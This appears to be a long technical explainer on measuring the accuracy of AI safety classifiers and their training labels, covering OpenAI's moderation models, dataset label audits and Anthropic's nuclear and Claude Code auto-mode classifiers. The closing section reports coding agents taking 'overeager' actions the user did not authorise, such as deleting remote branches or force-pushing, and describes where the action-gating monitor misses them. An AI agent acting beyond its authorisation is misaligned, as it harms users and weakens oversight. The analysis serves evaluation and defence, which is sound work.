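Recall looks nearly perfect because most of the harmful texts in the sample are there because the classifier flagged them. The sample includes only 14 harmful texts that it missed, all from the random half. The false positive rate looks very high because the sample overrepresents harmless texts that the classifier flagged. Precision is accurate only because the developer chose randomly among the flagged texts. Choosing those with scores closest to 0.5 would have distorted precision too.

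Inverse-probability weights, like those Pinterest uses, fix the problem in this example. Each of the 14 misses then counts as 500 texts, and the recall estimate returns to 59%, but with so few misses the interval runs from about 46% to 71%. The developer must have recorded every text's chance of selection, including any adjustment for metadata. If the sample consisted only of texts with scores nearest to 0.5, all other texts would have had no chance of selection, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

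Markov and colleagues tested on a separate validation set, which they describe only as about 5,500 samples from production traffic. At the rates in the first table, a random set of that size would contain about five self-harm texts and one or two hateful threats, far too few for a reliable AUPRC. If OpenAI enriched the set with harmful texts, the reported figures are based on more cases but overstate precision on ordinary traffic, because AUPRC rises with prevalence. The paper gives no false positive rate for live traffic.

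For privacy and legal reasons, OpenAI could not release its production test data, so the paper compares the classifier with Perspective, a comment-moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, on public data. OpenAI's classifier did better on the test set labelled under OpenAI's definitions, and Perspective did better on most of Jigsaw's categories. Markov and colleagues take this as evidence that test data needs to be labelled under the same definitions as the classifier's training data.

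### Checks on the labels

OpenAI's labellers worked for outside vendors, and OpenAI tried to leave them little room for personal judgement. It wrote definitions that overlapped as little as possible and divided the broad categories by severity. Regular calibration sessions covered borderline cases and texts on which a labeller and an internal auditor disagreed, and OpenAI then added examples to the instructions.

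Auditing a random sample of labels would have revealed little, since more than 96% of random texts were harmless. Auditors instead checked 20 texts per category, ten that labellers had marked harmful and ten that the classifier considered more than 50% likely to be harmful. They summarised the result as an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This is a quick check on which categories or labellers need attention, but a weak estimate of the label error rate. Even if the auditor upholds all ten harmful labels, the Wilson interval for the labellers' precision runs from 72% to 100%. The auditor would also never see a harmful text that both the labeller and the classifier missed.

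To find errors already in the training set, OpenAI periodically split the data in two, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. Staff audited a random portion of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, labellers redid the labels for all the mismatched texts. This rule is lenient because nearly a third of the mismatched texts could have wrong labels without triggering the relabelling. The check would also miss any mistake that labellers made consistently, because the models would learn to reproduce it. Markov and colleagues do not report how many labels these checks reversed.

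### Phrases that triggered the classifier

A classifier can learn a false association from correctly labeled examples. One version of OpenAI's classifier rated the phrase "all immigrants." as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. An earlier version did the same with "black women."

To find such phrases systematically, the researchers deleted words and word fragments from each training text until the classifier's score fell below 0.8. On average, the texts shrank from 722 characters to 16. They used keyword lists and other companies' classifiers to estimate that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. They reviewed the other 3% by hand and found that full stops raised the score and that the classifier had apparently memorised some training texts. Testers who tried to fool the classifier also found that a "#" raised the hate score, probably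 because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

To fix this, OpenAI used templates to generate pairs of sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object, such as a black blanket. These pairs were among 69,000 synthetic examples that raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551 but lowered it for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. Larger amounts of synthetic text with unchecked labels made the classifier worse.

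The researchers acknowledged that the bias remained and that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score. Three years later, an outside study, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), found a similar fault in commercial moderation services. It sent more than five million queries to five services, including OpenAI's, and found that they often relied on the names of groups to predict hate speech. All five missed hateful messages that used coded language, and they wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and posts arguing against hatred. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the other three on coded messages.

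### Later versions of the endpoint

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a new moderation model based on GPT-4o. It accepts images as well as text and has new categories for advice on committing crimes. On an internal test in 40 languages, it improved on its predecessor by 42%. OpenAI calibrated the scores so that about 80% of texts scoring 0.8 should break the rules. That holds only on traffic similar to the data used for calibration. If violations are ten times rarer on a customer's service, and the texts are otherwise alike, only about 29% of texts scoring 0.8 would break the rules.

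This was still the current model in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The document says OpenAI built the training data with the same loop of production samples, active learning and expert labels, but the only results it gives are from the time of release, on public data. These results appear to be from the 2022 test set. AUPRC rose from 0.619 to 0.832 for harassment and from 0.737 to 0.875 for violence, but fell from 0.797 to 0.790 for hate and from 0.970 to 0.950 for sexual content. Changes in the definitions may explain part of these differences.

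Customers set their own rules for acting on the scores, and OpenAI warns in its developer guide that these rules may need recalibrating as it upgrades the model. OpenAI also notes that a safe reply, such as a refusal, can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

### Supplying the policy at the time of use

A classifier trained on labelled examples learns a policy only through the labels, so if the developer changes a definition, people have to relabel the affected examples and the developer has to retrain. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation*, published in August 2023, describes a partial solution. Experts label a small set of examples, GPT-4 labels the same set from the written policy, and the experts use the disagreements to clarify the policy. To save computation, OpenAI then trained a smaller model on GPT-4's labels, according to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo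 a rapid transformation with GPT-4*. The smaller model would still need retraining whenever the policy changed.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely downloadable language models that remove that step. They take a policy and a text and return a verdict with written reasoning. A games forum could write a one-paragraph definition of cheating, test it and revise it the same day. The models are based on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

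OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives three results for each model. One is from an internal test in which the model received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The other two are F1 scores on the public 2022 moderation set and on ToxicChat, a benchmark of questions that users sent to a chatbot.

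| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before safeguard fine-tuning) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before safeguard fine-tuning) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

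Accuracy on each policy is higher than 46.3%. If errors are independent, it would be about 86% with five policies per text and about 93% with ten. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, or how the errors divide between false alarms and misses. The 2022 set has been public for years, so newer models may have seen it in training. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Omni-UBench* (2026).

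OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning takes too much time and computation to run on everything. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computation. In fields such as biology, OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to pick out relevant content for Safety Reasoner to review. The small classifiers still need labelled examples, and the content they miss never reaches Safety Reasoner. If a small classifier caught 95% of harmful texts and Safety Reasoner recognised 90% of those, the combined recall would be 85.5%.

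In an outside test, *Exstill* (2026) ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on a thousand prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that only seem toxic, and the model wrongly flagged 90.5% of them. Two versions of another public classifier, Qwen3Guard, flagged 73% and 82%, and the paper's own classifiers flagged 7% and 15%. These were the benchmark's hardest prompts, so the 90.5% figure is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. It also depends on the policy supplied by the testers, who were promoting a competing system.

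Models of this kind may not follow the policy they receive. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting the rule that a harmful example broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built to enforce custom policies, did so in only 36%. A later audit, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), found that *LPG*'s own model could usually identify the relevant rule, but that its verdict barely depended on the rule's content.

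Neither result covers gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI's technical report contains no such test. A developer who changes a definition can skip retraining but still needs examples labelled under the new definition to check that the verdicts have changed to match.

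## How accurate the labels are: audits of public safety datasets

Evaluators judge a safeguard classifier by how often it matches a dataset's labels, but a low score can have several causes. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on 180 items from each of two public datasets. It matched 98% of the labels in XSTest, which tests whether classifiers overreact to harmless requests, but only 57% of those in BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and chatbot answers. The lower score could mean that the model is bad at classifying this kind of text, that BeaverTails follows a different policy from the one the model received, or that many of the labels are wrong.

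Measuring how accurate a dataset's labels are requires rechecking them. The label error rate is the share of labels that careful review under the written policy would reverse.

### How labels go wrong

Some errors are slips. A labeller who reads hundreds of texts a day will sometimes press the wrong key or miss a sentence near the end of a long conversation. Slips are more or less random, and a second reader usually catches them.

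Careful labellers can still disagree when the policy is unclear, and more training does little to help until someone rewrites the definitions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, point out that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has two classes for the same swimsuit, so a labeller can only guess between them. Safety researchers run into this problem when they combine datasets. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, merged nine datasets, some of which used different names for similar violations while others recorded only whether a text was safe. They concluded that carrying over the old labels would introduce errors, so they relabelled everything.

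Competent people can also disagree about how a clear policy applies. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic had crowd workers attack a language model and rate how well their own attacks worked. The dataset's documentation calls these ratings subjective and "inherently noisy". When experts disagree about a case, a single label does not record the disagreement.

A labelling rule or a model can make the same mistake every time. A keyword rule that marks every text containing "kill" as harmful will also mark questions about how to kill a frozen computer program. In *Protect*, which describes a classifier from the company FutureAGI, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) checked their source datasets by hand and found that many labels reflected keywords rather than the meaning of the text. They also cite controlled studies in which ignoring the surrounding conversation led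 to wrong labels on about 5% of posts.

Language models also pass on their own tendencies when they label data. For *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to assign harm categories and jailbreak strategies to training examples already labeled "unsafe". They warn that the tasks trained on these labels are only weakly supervised.

Training data can also include explanations that justify wrong labels. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained classifiers to reason before they decide. To produce the training examples, they gave the model DeepSeek-R1 each conversation with its label and asked it to explain the label, so if a label was wrong, the model was asked to justify the wrong label. They filtered out repetitive and overlong explanations, but list the lack of a thorough check on correctness as a limitation.

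### Checks on the people who label

One inexpensive way to check a labeller is to mix items with known answers into their queue and count the mistakes. This measures careless errors, but the known items are mostly clear cases, so the check reveals little about accuracy on borderline ones. Detecting a low error rate also takes many items. For example, a labeller who mislabels 1% of harmless texts has a 37% chance of labelling 100 known harmless items without a mistake.

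In double labelling, two people label the same item without seeing each other's answers, and a third person settles any disagreement, a step called adjudication. If each labeller makes random slips on 5% of items, the two will differ on 9.5% of items and make the same mistake on 0.25%. But the third person never sees the items on which the first two agree, so adjudication can't correct a misreading of the policy that both share.

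Two labellers can agree on nearly everything simply because harm is rare and both mark almost nothing as harmful. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which the labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each marked items at random, at their own usual rate. Suppose two labellers read the same 1,000 conversations.

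| | B: harmful | B: allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: allowed | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two labelers agreed on 98% of the conversations. Each marked 2% as harmful, so by chance they would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.08%, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. The raw agreement obscures how much they differed on harmful content. They agreed on only ten of the 30 conversations that at least one of them marked as harmful. If both had marked half of the conversations as harmful, the same 98% agreement would give a kappa of 0.96.

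Reports of kappa therefore need to include the share of harmful items in the sample. Suleymanov and colleagues report a kappa of 0.786 for three people who labelled chatbot responses to nine kinds of attack. If half the responses were harmful, any two labellers would have agreed on roughly 89% of them.

OpenAI reported that clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which it called fair agreement. These figures are raw agreement. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician rejected half of the replies, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if each rejected a fifth.

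If every reply has a correct verdict and clinicians make mistakes independently and equally often, these figures imply that each clinician is right 82% to 87% of the time. This suggests that a single expert's verdict is a weak standard for measuring a classifier in this area. The clinicians were judging a model's replies, however, so the figures do not measure the error rate of any classifier's training labels.

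High agreement between annotators does not show that the labels are correct, because two people who apply the same bad keyword rule will have a kappa of 1.

### Finding suspect labels with a model

Rechecking every label is expensive, so researchers often use a model to pick out suspicious ones. Confident learning, a method from Northcutt and colleagues, has five steps.

1. Split the data into parts, train a classifier on all but one of them, and have it score the part it has not seen. Repeat until every item has a score from a classifier that did not train on it.
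2. For each class, take the items that carry its label and average the probability that the classifier gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Check whether each item's probability for any class reaches that class's threshold. If so, count the item in a table under its given label and the class it reached, choosing the more probable class if there are several. Leave out items that reach no threshold.
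4. Scale up the counts so that they match the number of items with each label. The cells where the two classes differ now estimate the number of wrong labels.
5. Remove the suspect items and retrain the classifier. Alternatively, send them to people for review.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 for "harmful" and 0.95 for "allowed". An item labelled "allowed" with a harm probability of 0.85 is a suspected error, because 0.85 is above the "harmful" threshold. An item labelled "harmful" with a harm probability of 0.10 is not flagged, because its probability of 0.90 for "allowed" is below 0.95. Separate thresholds keep the method from flagging too many items when a classifier is overconfident about one class.

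For example, suppose 1,000 items are labeled "harmful", 500 of them reach a threshold, and 50 of those 500 reach the threshold for "allowed". Step 4 applies that 10% rate to all 1,000 items, so the method estimates that 100 of the labels are wrong.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. A keyword rule breaks this assumption because its errors depend on the words in the text. A classifier trained on such labels learns to associate "kill" with harm. It therefore gives the question about the frozen program a high probability of being harmful, and its prediction matches the wrong label. OpenAI's two-halves check has the same weakness.

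The labels that confident learning flags as wrong may also differ from those that people consider wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and found that the errors the method flagged did not match well with those that people recognised.

Some examples suspected of being mislabeled are correctly labeled but difficult. Sreedhar and colleagues tried to distinguish difficult examples from mislabeled ones by having a trained classifier judge each example in the public dataset WildGuardMix four times. The classifier matched the label all four times for 85% of examples. The researchers counted an example as difficult if the classifier matched its label two or three times, and giving these examples extra weight in further training improved the classifier's performance by 0.5%. Examples whose labels it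 matched once or never would be a natural place to look for wrong labels.

### What audits of public datasets found

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used confident learning to flag suspect labels in ten widely used test sets, and people then checked them. They confirmed errors in an average of 3.3% of labels, which is a lower limit because nobody checked the labels that the method had not flagged. Removing or correcting the errors did not change the ranking of models on these benchmarks, but *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) cites the audit as evidence that such errors can change rankings.

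*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known audit of safety data. Zhu and colleagues built 11 datasets from public sources, including online comments, Anthropic's red-team conversations and BeaverTails, and used an automated framework to look for errors. On average, they found and fixed errors in 6.16% of the labels. They automated the search because cleaning the data by hand would have been expensive, so the 6.16% figure depends on the framework's criteria for an error.

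By contrast, five researchers read every item in *ATBench* (2026), a test set of 1,000 recorded agent sessions, and changed only a small number of the safe and unsafe labels. The sessions were synthetic and had already passed automatic filters, which may explain the low number. The reviewers also belonged to the team that built the dataset and were deciding whether to keep existing labels. People labeling from scratch might have disagreed with those labels more often.

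The error rate also depends on how researchers select the items. Suppose 1% of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a classifier gives the correct verdict 95% of the time, whether or not the label is right. It will disagree with about 59 labels, of which nine or ten are wrong, so label errors make up 16% of the disagreements, compared with 1% of the whole set. Checking disagreements is therefore an efficient way to find errors, but a test set built from items where models disagree with the label will contain many bad labels.

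ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?*, its creators removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and still estimated that 14.7% of the rest were mislabeled. Safety benchmarks built from prompts that classifiers often misjudge may also contain many mislabeled examples.

### Relabelling with language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to replace labels as well as to find suspicious ones. For *Protect*, Avinash and colleagues sorted text from public datasets and private company data into four categories: toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain each item and propose a new label. They checked samples of its proposals and refined the process over several rounds.

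| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 48,218 | 17,004 |
| Changed from allowed to harmful | 341 | 1,353 |
| Changed from harmful to allowed | 9,738 | 2,104 |
| Share of labels changed | 20.90% | 20.33% |

For text, 97% of the label changes were from harmful to allowed. Gemini reversed between 32% and 46% of the harmful labels, but only 1% to 2% of the allowed ones. These are ranges because the paper's counts of harmful and allowed texts could date from before or after the relabelling. A classifier trained on the original labels would have learned to raise many false alarms.

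The 20.90% measures disagreement with Gemini, so it is not quite a label error rate. Avinash and colleagues describe their checks on Gemini's labels only as "qualitative audits" and don't report how often Gemini was right. Some of the changes may also reflect the move to new categories, since a text that broke a rule in its original dataset might fit none of the four categories used here.

The image counts conflict with the paper's rule of keeping every image labelled harmful. The 2,104 changes to "allowed" may be proposals that the researchers did not adopt. If so, only about 8% of the image labels changed.

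The relabelling covered the test data as well as the training data. *Protect* reports that its classifier outperforms others, including Meta's Llama Guard 4 and GPT-4.1, but part of that advantage may come from agreement with Gemini, because a competitor that was right where Gemini was wrong would be marked wrong.

Mo and colleagues relabeled GuardZoo, their combined dataset of 32,460 conversations, using three models from different companies to reduce the dependence on any one model. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each judged whether a conversation was safe and, if not, which of 15 categories it violated. The researchers accepted a label only if all three models agreed on both points. The models agreed on 20,133 conversations (62%), and people decided the labels for the other 12,327.

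The models may have disagreed about safety less than 38% of the time, because the 38% that went to people may include conversations that the models agreed were unsafe but put in different categories. About a third of the unsafe conversations ended up with more than one category.

The human labellers came from a data company and had to pass an exam. Mo and colleagues reviewed a first batch of 200 conversations themselves, and daily spot checks followed. They call the resulting labels highly reliable, but they report neither a kappa nor an error rate when describing this process. Even if the first batch had no mistakes, the error rate could still have been 1.5%, by the rule of three.

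The unanimous labels are harder to assess because people adjudicated only the disputed ones. Suppose each model wrongly judges 10% of conversations safe or unsafe. If their errors are independent, all three will make the same mistake on one conversation in a thousand, and only 0.14% of the unanimous verdicts will be wrong. But if all three also misjudge another 3% of conversations, the error rate among the unanimous verdicts rises to about 4.2%. Using models from different companies should reduce shared mistakes, but people would have to label a random sample of the unanimous cases to measure how many remain.

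### Random flips and systematic errors

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested how much wrong labels harm a classifier. Na trained LeanGuard, a small classifier, on 127,465 public examples, then repeated the training with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped at random. The table shows the F1 scores of LeanGuard and a smaller model, T5, on public benchmarks, averaged over three tasks.

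| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 |
| T5 | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost 0.81 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost 1.55. LeanGuard's figures come from a single training run, but the steady decline is clearly larger than the variation Na found between runs on unflipped labels, about 0.3 points.

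It may seem surprising that a classifier can learn from data in which nearly a third of the labels are wrong. Suppose that texts of a certain kind are harmful with probability p, and that each label flips with probability η. The share of these texts labelled "harmful" is then

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

If 30% of labels flip at random, a kind of text that is harmful 90% of the time is labeled "harmful" 66% of the time, and a kind that is harmful 10% of the time is labeled "harmful" 34% of the time. The first kind is still labeled harmful more often, and a kind that is harmful exactly half the time is still labeled harmful half the time. So with enough examples, a classifier learns almost the same boundary as it would from correct labels.

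Even random label flips can cause problems in deployment, because they push a classifier's scores towards the middle. With 30% of labels flipped, an ideally trained classifier would never give a score above 0.7, so a developer who kept a threshold of 0.8 would flag nothing. The noise experiment reports only F1, not recall at a low false positive rate. Without added noise, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items at a false positive rate of 1%, and even that rate is far too high for most live traffic.

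Na describes the flipped labels as realistic noise, but the errors in *Protect* look very different. If Gemini's verdicts are correct, the original labels marked roughly 30% of harmless texts as harmful but only about 2% of harmful texts as allowed. With a as the first of these error rates and b as the second, the share of texts labelled "harmful" becomes

a + (1 − a − b)p

This reaches 50% when p is about 29%. A classifier trained on such labels would therefore flag texts that are probably harmless, even if the errors were random within each class.

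Labeling errors that follow a pattern in the text do more damage than random ones. A training set of 100,000 texts might include 1,000 harmless programming questions containing the word "kill". If 10% of all labels flip at random, about 900 of these questions keep the label "allowed", and the classifier learns to let them through. If a keyword rule instead marks all 1,000 as harmful and makes no other mistakes, only 1% of the labels are wrong, but the classifier learns to block every such question because it can't distinguish the mistake from a policy against them.

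A low label error rate is not very reassuring if the errors are concentrated in one kind of text. An audit needs to show which topics and phrasings the errors affect, and whether harmless items are being labeled harmful or the reverse.

### Correcting a prevalence estimate

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Pinterest uses to remove the effect of labelling errors from its prevalence estimates, follows from a short calculation. Let π be the true prevalence, r the labeller's recall and f the labeller's false positive rate. The labeller correctly marks a share rπ of all items as harmful and wrongly marks a share f(1 − π), so the measured prevalence m is

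m = rπ + f(1 − π) = f + (r − f)π

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (m − f) / (r − f)

Suppose again that 100 of a million conversations, or 0.01%, are harmful. A labeller who catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones will mark 90 + 9,999 = 10,089 conversations. The measured prevalence is about 1.01%, a hundred times the true figure, and under 1% of the marked conversations are harmful. The correction, (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), gives the true 0.01%.

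As in the Pinterest example, a small error in the assumed false positive rate causes a large error in the corrected prevalence. If the developer assumes a rate of 0.9%, the corrected prevalence is 0.12%, twelve times the true value, and if the developer assumes 1.1%, the corrected prevalence is negative. To estimate prevalence to within half of its true value, the developer would need to measure the false positive rate on about 19 million items that careful reviewers had confirmed as harmless.

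Having other people reread the marked conversations is far cheaper. If a second labeller has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently, 81 harmful and about 100 harmless conversations remain marked. A third labeller would reduce these to 73 harmful conversations and 1 harmless one. The extra readings remove almost all the false alarms but raise the number of harmful conversations missed from 10 to 27. They don't help if all three labellers misread the policy in the same way, because the same harmless conversations stay marked each time.

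### What developers publish about their own labels

Commercial developers tend to describe how they check their labels without publishing how many were wrong. Neither OpenAI's 2022 paper nor its 2026 document on the current moderation model gives the number of labels that its checks reversed.

Other published figures measure something slightly different from the error rate in training labels. Meta's enforcement precision covers only content the company acted against. Pinterest's comparisons with human reviewers show how good its labelling models are, but not how many errors are in the data used to train its enforcement models. FutureAGI reports how many labels it changed for *Protect*, but not how many of the final labels are wrong.

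Anthropic has had a government agency check the labels for its nuclear weapons classifier. For Claude Fable 5, it relabelled data by rewriting the classifier's constitution, the written rules Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

A developer could measure the label error rate without releasing any private conversations. Reviewers would relabel a random sample of the training data under the written policy without seeing the existing labels, and the developer would publish the share they reversed. If they reversed 60 of 1,000 labels, the estimated error rate would be 6%, with a Wilson interval of 4.7% to 7.6%. A separate sample of 1,000 for each of 15 categories would take 15,000 labels, compared with the roughly 730,000 needed to estimate recall from random traffic in the example of a million conversations.

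## Two classifiers tested on small labelled sets: nuclear weapons and coding-agent actions

Anthropic has published test results for two classifiers whose labels were especially hard to obtain. One detects conversations about building nuclear weapons, and the experts who can label those conversations work with classified information. The other blocks a coding agent's actions when they go beyond what the user asked for, so the right label depends on what that user meant by a short instruction. For each classifier, one of the two main error rates was probably measured on fewer than a hundred examples.

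### Nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the nuclear stockpile, began testing Claude in April 2024. Its staff tried to extract dangerous nuclear information from the model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that help distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's security classification allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they used it to build a classifier.

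The agency had to protect classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts instead of their own data. Anthropic used examples from the agency to generate hundreds of harmful and harmless prompts, each with an intended label. Anthropic ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the agency, which checked that the scores matched the right labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

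This gave the labels a limited expert check. The agency's staff could see the classifier's scores, which may have influenced their judgments. Anthropic doesn't say how many labels the agency disputed, or whether it wrote new prompts after each round. If it reused the old ones, the final scores partly reflect how well it had fixed known mistakes.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its verdicts were correct overall. From these figures a reader can work out how much of the test was harmful. If the harmful share is h, then

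accuracy = 0.948h + (1 − h) = 1 − 0.052h

Setting this equal to 0.962 gives h = 0.038/0.052, or about 73%.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 would be harmful and only 81 harmless, so by the rule of three the false positive rate could be as high as 3.7%, or 370 false flags per 10,000 harmless conversations of the same kind. The published percentages would also fit a test of 316 prompts with 12 misses, which would lower this upper limit only to about 3.5%. The detection rate is better supported, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 97%.

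Anthropic's announcement led with the 96% accuracy, but a program that flagged every prompt would have scored 73% on this test.

### What live traffic added

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier was already running on a limited amount of Claude traffic when Anthropic announced it in August 2025. Real conversations were less clear-cut than the synthetic ones. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

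A later step in Anthropic's monitoring, hierarchical summarisation, corrected these mistakes by reviewing many flagged conversations together. A question about a country's nuclear weapons may look suspicious on its own, but less so beside dozens of others about the same event. This step can't recover conversations the classifier missed.

Live use also provided a blind test. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, employees who attack its systems to find weaknesses, sent deliberately harmful prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. This is better evidence than a test by people who know what they are trying to trigger, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the red-teamers sent or whether the classifier missed any. The red-teamers presumably know which prompts they sent, so Anthropic could have calculated the classifier's recall on them. It didn't publish recall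 or a false positive rate from live traffic.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. A test of accuracy can't settle this objection, because a classifier could match the NNSA's labels perfectly and still prevent no harm if Claude's answers contained nothing useful to a weapons builder. Even then, it might help Anthropic find people trying to misuse the model.

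The arrangement also depends on the agency's continued cooperation. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reported that the Department of Energy was reviewing its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology. If the partnership ended, Anthropic would lose the reviewers who can check new labels against classified knowledge.

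### Actions that the user did not authorise

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default it used to ask permission before each step, and users approved 93% of requests. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier makes these decisions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design and tests.

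Claude Code allows many actions without sending them to the classifier. It allows reading and searching files because neither can change anything, and edits to files inside the project because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier, a language model with written rules, judges the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then a slower check on whatever the first one flagged. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's commands but leaves out the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action.

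Whether an action is harmful depends on what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. Anthropic wants the classifier to block this, because the user may have meant only the local copies. If the user had named the remote branches, the same command would have been fine.

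Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Actions | Error | Quick check only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The false positive rate has by far the best support. The classifier blocked 40 of 10,000 actions, which gives a confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. But the actions came from Anthropic's own staff, whose projects and habits may differ from those of its customers. Anthropic doesn't say how it established that the 10,000 actions were harmless. If it assumed they were, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct.

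A wrong block causes little disruption here because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Wrong blocks are still fairly common over a whole session. If errors were independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Anthropic's customer Gusto, a software company, included a block. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure is hard to interpret because it is a per-session refusal rate, which counts correct and mistaken blocks alike. At Anthropic's published false positive rate, false alarms alone would produce a 10% rate if sessions averaged about 26 checked actions.

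### The 52 real cases

Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it tries to help but does more than the user would approve. The 17% miss rate corresponds to nine of the 52 overeager actions, with a Wilson interval of 9% to 30%. The quick check's 6.6% miss rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, since three misses would be 5.8% and four 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, but it may have averaged several runs.

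Anthropic found the cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in real work, and then someone has to notice and label it. The set leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and if those tend to be subtler, the classifier probably misses more than 17% of all overeager actions.

Anthropic also used the 52 cases to design the classifier. It tuned the quick check on them and used its set of overeager cases to compare versions with different inputs. A design chosen partly for its score on a set of cases usually does somewhat worse on new ones, so the 17% may be optimistic for this reason too.

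In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

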